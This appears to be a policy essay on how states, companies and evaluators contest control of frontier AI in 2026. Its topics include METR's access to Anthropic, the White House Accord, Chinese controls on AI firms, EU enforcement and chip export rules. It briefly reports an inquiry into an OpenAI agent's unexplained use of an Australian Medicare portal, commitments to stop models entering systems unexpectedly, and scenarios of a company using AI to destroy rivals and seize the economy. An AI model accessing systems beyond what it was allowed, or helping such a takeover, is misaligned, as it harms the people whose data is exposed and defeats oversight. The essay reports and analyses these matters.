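Anthropic carried out the part of the plan it could do alone. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the research organisation that had examined the Hugging Face attack. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

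A separate study shows what outsiders can learn about a company and what the company can still hide. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic had supplied and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic's researchers believed that AI was responsible for much of the speedup. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic therefore seems to have been speeding up in the same months that its chief executive called for a slowdown.

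METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe many of them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what caused the acceleration would help competitors accelerate too. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

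METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the companies it studies give it free access to their models. This arrangement is better than relying on an auditor whose income depends on its client, though a company could still end the access if it disliked the results.

In the example's terms, evaluators raise *q* but don't change *F*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. If she is right, Anthropic itself decides what to do next, because the policy is its own and no law requires it to slow down.

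OpenAI and Anthropic have since discussed a shared measure. In November Pachocki published the history of OpenAI's "pretraining loss", a score for how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He suggested that companies adopt common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that the score does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

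A formal agreement would also be legally risky. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and customers or rivals can sue them. Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. Officials can provide it under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits if they follow an approved voluntary agreement.

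### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is the broadest promise of the year. The one-page document commits the companies to controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord suggests turning these promises into law only "over time", and that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

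Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, led by the intelligence director Jay Clayton, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. The department's task force targets foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so its job is mostly to protect American AI, not to check whether developers keep their word.

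CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met Clayton's task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. Besides hiring auditors, they are to announce by 31 December how they will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

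Other laws may provide weak enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor would risk legal action. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department after the Fable order are much more binding, because officials can restore the licence requirement if the company breaks them. But those promises don't bind its rivals.

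*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways to get developers to pause when a model fails a safety test. They range from voluntary pauses under public pressure, through a shared auditor, to a legal duty to pause. The 2026 measures combined public pressure with some outside auditing, but none required a developer to pause.

Amodei accepts that voluntary steps aren't enough. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation in November alongside the steps Anthropic had taken itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's strategy of encouraging a "race to the top" in safety. He thinks the company also encourages a race to superintelligence by taking part in it, and that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate.

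### When the two sides become too close

Close cooperation could also give developers control over their regulators. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. A large developer might welcome strict rules because it can afford lawyers that its smaller competitors can't. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to build a "moat" against competitors.

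Amodei's answer is to exempt small companies. The main duties in California's and New York's AI safety laws apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But according to Kannegieter, start-ups dispute that these thresholds spare them the cost of compliance. They might be right if, for example, their customers or investors expect them to follow the same rules.

Capture can also favour companies that want fewer rules. Scott Kupor, one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, was a managing partner at a16z, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen helped fund the campaign for light regulation. This doesn't show that Kupor will favour his old firm. An administration can also be friendly to the industry as a whole but hostile to one company in it. Kupor serves alongside Emil Michael, who led the case against Anthropic.

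A developer might also become too important to fail. Governments rescued large banks in 2008 because their collapse would have ruined many other businesses. Anthropic has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, so its failure could hurt cloud companies, chip makers and their shareholders. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz says Trump intervened to bring back Nvidia's chief executive because the stock market fell, but he gives no evidence that this was the reason. Officials who fear a company's collapse can't credibly threaten to punish it severely. But a rescue would let them set conditions, as Parliament did with the East India Company.

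In the most extreme case, a company would no longer need the government at all. In October, Altman reportedly wrote to OpenAI's employees about three possible futures. He considered two acceptable: an independent global authority that supervises developers, or a single international laboratory through which they do all their work. In the third, which he called terrifying, one company would build an AI powerful enough to eliminate its competitors and take control of much of the economy. He speculated that the winner would begin by destroying everyone else's AI chips.

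These details come from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which translated another outlet's report, so they may not be Altman's exact words. In this account, he doesn't explain how OpenAI would restrain itself if it took the lead, and neither of his acceptable futures gives control to the US government. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, likewise lists a "rogue corporate actor" among those who might use powerful AI to seize control. The industry will find it harder to dismiss the state's concern as paranoia when the heads of both leading companies describe rule by a company as a danger. Their statements don't reduce that danger, though, and an executive planning a coup would also have good reason to make them.

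### Patel's warning about safety laws

The obvious remedy is a law that lets a public agency inspect developers and stop dangerous models. According to The Decoder, Amodei proposed such a power in June, with mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He compared this to the technical inspections aircraft must pass.

Patel thinks this is naive. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a power-hungry leader could make them mean almost anything. Officials might ban a model that criticises the president's tariffs on the grounds that it manipulates people. They might call a model's refusal to help with mass surveillance a security threat, or treat any model with its own sense of right and wrong as an "autonomy risk". He points out that the Pentagon had already used laws unrelated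 to AI against Anthropic, and asks why anyone would give the same government a law written specifically for AI.

He thinks the best objection is that some regulation is inevitable, and useful because it could help developers slow down together. He admits that he doesn't know how to design an agency that a government wouldn't be tempted to abuse.

The disputes of 2026 support Patel's view of officials, but they also weaken his case against new law. The Fable order relied on a broad export law with few safeguards, and a well-written AI law could supply them. The new law would help developers only if Congress also stopped officials from using the older, vaguer laws for the same purpose, because otherwise the government would have one more law to use against them.

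Law can also limit how the government uses AI. Patel wants legislation against using AI for mass surveillance, censorship and political control, because he doesn't expect companies' refusals to stop a determined government. Such a law would also make disputes like the Pentagon's less likely. If Congress had banned the surveillance Amodei feared, "all lawful uses" would have excluded it, and he would have had less reason to insist on his own terms.

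Governments can evade these laws too. Patel describes how the National Security Agency (NSA) collected almost every American's phone records under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials argued that all the records were relevant because some might be useful one day, and a secret court agreed. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court found that the law didn't authorise it, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The legal limit worked in the end, but only because an insider had told the public what the agency was doing. A law on government AI would need inspectors who could see how agencies used their models, just as outside evaluators now see inside Anthropic.

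## Does the argument hold outside the United States?

If the pressure to control developers comes from the nature of the state, other governments should face it too, whatever their constitution. But most of them have no leading developer at home and rely on American or Chinese companies, which are subject to those countries' governments. A government may therefore clash with its own developer, with a foreign developer, or with the foreign state that can give that developer orders.

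| Opponent | Example | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own developer | China restricts foreign travel by staff of DeepSeek and Alibaba | License the company, direct it or stop its staff from leaving | It may damage an industry it needs |
| A foreign developer | Australia examines an OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare portal | Fine the company or exclude it from the market | Most of the staff, models and records are abroad |
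| The foreign state behind a developer | Washington's order of June 2026 cuts off foreign users of Fable | Retaliate through trade or find another supplier | It is usually the weaker side |

### How China controls its technology companies

The Chinese Communist Party could control technology companies long before any of them trained a leading AI model. Company law obliges private firms to let party members organise inside them, and most large technology companies have a party committee. State-backed investors also hold small "golden shares", known in China as special management shares. In 2021 one such investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion.

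The party's best-known use of its power involved Ant Group, a payments and lending company that grew out of the online retailer Alibaba. In October 2020 Ant was about to sell shares worth at least $34 billion, in what would have been the largest listing ever. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that China's regulators held back innovation and that its banks had a "pawnshop" mentality. Officials summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to begin.

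Officials had a serious regulatory case against Ant. It had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks and other investors would have borne most of the losses. But regulators knew about Ant's business when they approved the listing days before the speech. As in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the order of events suggests that public criticism affected at least the timing of the officials' response.

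Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Ant had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of the company, reducing his voting rights from more than 50% to about 6%. That July Ant paid a fine of roughly $1 billion and offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, compared with the more than $300 billion investors had expected in 2020. Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025.

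Beijing's treatment of Ant supports Ben Thompson's view that a state will subordinate a company that builds an independent power base. It also shows that a company doesn't need advanced AI to provoke this response. Beijing disciplined ride-hailing and private tutoring companies in the same period, although none of them could have threatened the army.

### The AI cases of 2026

Manus makes AI agents and has no leading model of its own. It began in China in 2022, moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese officials summoned two Manus founders to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Meta said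 the deal complied fully with the law.

On 27 April China's planning agency ordered the companies to undo Manus's sale to Meta. The order alarmed founders and investors who had hoped that moving to Singapore would protect them from both Beijing and Washington (Small, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose data (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

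By May, officials had told some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* says officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. In September they extended the rule to the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The summary adds that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and another developer, Moonshot AI, on suspicion of passing users' requests to Claude.

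China also began treating AI models as strategic exports. In July, the Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) links these talks partly to concern about American models such as Mythos. On 16 October, the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it would ban exports of some, including models trained on China's most sensitive data and certain tools that write malicious code, and require licences for others.

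Licences would cover the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three tests for such a model:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use.

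The largest known Chinese training runs used about a fifth of the computing limit, but four Chinese models already exceeded the size limit. The proposal would also make it harder to repeat what Manus did, because putting Chinese technology under a foreign owner's control would need a licence even if the company had moved abroad.

China's Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Washington gave similar reasons for restricting Fable. The American order covered people who used a model through Anthropic's servers and never received its weights, whereas China's proposal would exempt access through apps, websites and online services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The proposal would restrict transfers of the technology itself, but it would exempt material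 that was already public and simplify the procedure for open-source exports.

The proposal was still a draft on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared, but a duty to register such exports took effect immediately in October. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

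### Harmony or prior submission?

Press accounts of these cases mention no lawsuit against the Chinese government and no developer publicly refusing an order. This could mean that the companies and the party want the same things, or that the companies know they would lose if they resisted.

Chinese developers and the state do share some interests. The developers publish their models' weights to win users and trust, and Beijing gains influence when foreigners build on Chinese technology. But the party doesn't dictate everything the developers do. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that officials already had the power to limit open releases and hadn't used it. When Alibaba kept its best model closed in the spring, DeepSeek and Moonshot still released theirs openly, so Alibaba was probably making a business decision.

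The travel rules are better evidence of submission. If officials trusted founders to stay, they would have little reason to require approval for their families' holidays. Manus moved to Singapore before its sale, and the treatment of its founders would discourage others from trying the same.

The earlier worked example of a showdown shows how a state can gain full control of AI without a public fight. Control of AI is worth 100 in each period, and each side loses 15 in a showdown. If a Chinese developer has a 5% chance of winning, it can expect 0.05 × 100 − 15 = −10 from a showdown, so it would rather accept the state's terms. If the Communist Party also expects its advantage to last, it has no reason to strike early. The United States had more conflict partly because Anthropic could sue, criticise officials and keep most of its customers.

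China therefore fits the prediction that states won't leave powerful AI outside their control. But its example can't show that every state behaves this way, because an authoritarian party may want to control any large organisation. China's decisions also aren't independent of Washington's. The proposed computing limit matches one that President Biden used in 2023, and Chinese officials had just watched the United States restrict Anthropic's models. Some of the similarity between the two countries' policies may come from rivalry and imitation.

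### The European Union and companies it doesn't host

Other democracies would be a better test, but few have a developer strong enough to worry them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral. Thompson's argument predicts conflict only with a company that could become a rival power, so this support is consistent with the argument but does little to test it.

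The EU mostly has to regulate American companies. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and document how the models work. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of these, a tenth of the threshold in China's proposal.

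On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, require safety measures and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue, or about $2 billion based on a full year at its latest quarter's rate.

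Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers, especially since it can make early enquiries in private. Its cases against technology companies usually take years. It opened one against X in December 2023 under a law on online platforms and fined the company €120 million two years later, the first fine under that law.

The Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model, which gives it some of the same power over developers that officials used in Washington. But it acts under a published law that covers every company above a threshold, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. This suggests that a government can try to control powerful AI without singling out a company or taking it over.

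A government that doesn't host a developer has weaker means of enforcement. The European Commission can't vet Anthropic's researchers, direct its data centres or take over its offices in San Francisco. It can threaten a company's access to about 450 million customers, but the company can also withhold a product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models in the EU because the rules were unpredictable. European businesses lose access whether the regulator blocks a product or the company withholds it.

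In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) adds that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. Switching suppliers also takes time, so if a hospital system can't do without a model, an order to withdraw it could hurt patients before it hurt the developer.

### The Medicare portal

Australia is holding an inquiry into how an agent from OpenAI, a foreign company, came to use a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, a government wanted a company to do more for it.

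Australian officials have some leverage because Australia has authority over its own portal and OpenAI does business there. They can ask for records, change the portal's security or refuse to buy OpenAI's products. But the fullest evidence of an agent's actions and instructions would normally be on the developer's computers. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. A foreign regulator would need similar access, either with the company's consent or with help from the American authorities.

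The access shows how a developer can come into conflict with a state without setting out to challenge it. The access alone doesn't show that OpenAI intended to enter the system or that anyone copied patients' records. Such disputes may become more common as agents act for more people, even if no developer gains anything like military power.

### When another state controls the supply

The June order was a problem for every country with Fable users. Anthropic was obeying the US Commerce Department, so a foreign ministry would have gained little by complaining to the company. Any country that had built an essential service on Fable or Mythos 5 would have needed the US government's permission to restore that service.

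A chip rule issued in November reaches further, requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced American AI chips to any data centre that they know provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, although American companies with data centres there are exempt if they report monthly.

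Washington thinks chips are more likely to reach China through these countries, even if they have not necessarily broken any rule. It may also punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia can therefore have a local owner, obey local law and still depend on decisions made in Washington.

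Clancy and Naugle suggest measuring a country's AI sovereignty partly by the share of its computing power that it controls. A country can raise this share by giving up foreign computers, but it then has less computing power. Suppose it controls 10 units and rents 90 from abroad, so it controls 10% of the 100 units it uses. If it stops renting, its share rises to 100%, but it has only 10 units left.

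### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario from June 2026, describes where such dependence could lead. AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote it in a personal capacity. Some of them had invested in European AI companies, which would benefit from the public spending the scenario recommends.

In the scenario, an open model as capable as Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware in 2027, and the United States and China both ban the most advanced open models. By 2029, demand for computing power exceeds supply. The United States divides other countries into tiers and halves the computing power that most of Europe can buy from American cloud companies. EU members can't agree to retaliate. In 2031, Washington demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. The scenario opens with the American vice president threatening to cut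 off computing power unless European leaders agree (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*).

In this scenario, Europe can be in conflict with the state behind a developer without being in conflict with the developer itself. Europe could lose control of its economy even if no American company defied a European government. A European law requiring developers to behave responsibly wouldn't help much, because the developers would be obeying their own government.

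The events of 2026 make parts of the scenario easier to believe. The United States has already restricted a model by nationality and required licences for chips by country. The final ultimatum depends on many more assumptions. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner sets out what it requires: AI must transform the economy within years, Europe's models must stay too far behind to rely on, and open models must stop being an alternative. If the bans on open models failed, or the best models spread slowly through the economy, an American threat to withdraw access would do much less damage.

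Another reply, *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, warns about pressure that already exists, citing lobbying by American technology companies and calls from US diplomats in Brussels to suspend the AI Act. It suggests that fear of falling behind could persuade Europeans to give up their rules before anyone threatens to cut them off. Washington has also retaliated against enforcement. Weeks after the fine on X, it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the law on platforms, from entering the United States.

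### Trade, open models and the cost of independence

American developers also depend on other countries. They need chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, along with Japanese materials and South Korean memory, and revenue from abroad helps pay for their data centres. If the US government cuts off its allies, it therefore hurts American companies and encourages customers to look elsewhere. This may be one reason the Fable order lasted only 18 days, although Anthropic's concessions are a more direct explanation.

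Trade protects a country only if it can use its position in the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, but a threat to withhold its chipmaking machines would also hurt Dutch workers and invite American retaliation. *Europe 2031* recommends a coalition that includes Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, since several suppliers acting together would be harder to punish. Each member would still be tempted to make its own deal with the United States. Many countries have no comparable product to withhold.

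Open-weight models are a cheaper protection, since no foreign government can withdraw a model that a ministry has already downloaded. But Transpacifica notes that Chinese companies supply nearly all current open models, so Beijing could cut off new ones. A country would then still have its old models, but attackers and competitors would be using better ones.

Building a national model costs far more. Anthropic's named computing contracts alone would cost the company about $91 billion a year over seven years. In 2024, only the United States, China and Russia spent more than that on their armed forces. A smaller country could spend a few billion dollars and get a model that was out of date within months. The country might still depend on foreign chips and software. Tran warns that owning a facility gives a government little control if a supplier decides how the facility works.

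Critics of national AI programmes are therefore right about most attempts to match the leading developers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power comes from adoption, governments would do more good by spending the money on training engineers and modernising public services. *Europe 2031* itself argues that replacing American models with weaker European ones could leave hospitals and companies more vulnerable to cyberattacks.

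The case for spending is stronger when the aim is insurance. To keep paying pensions and admitting patients during a dispute with Washington, a country needs an adequate model, not the world's best, on computers it controls. It also needs staff who can run the model and public services that have practised switching to it.
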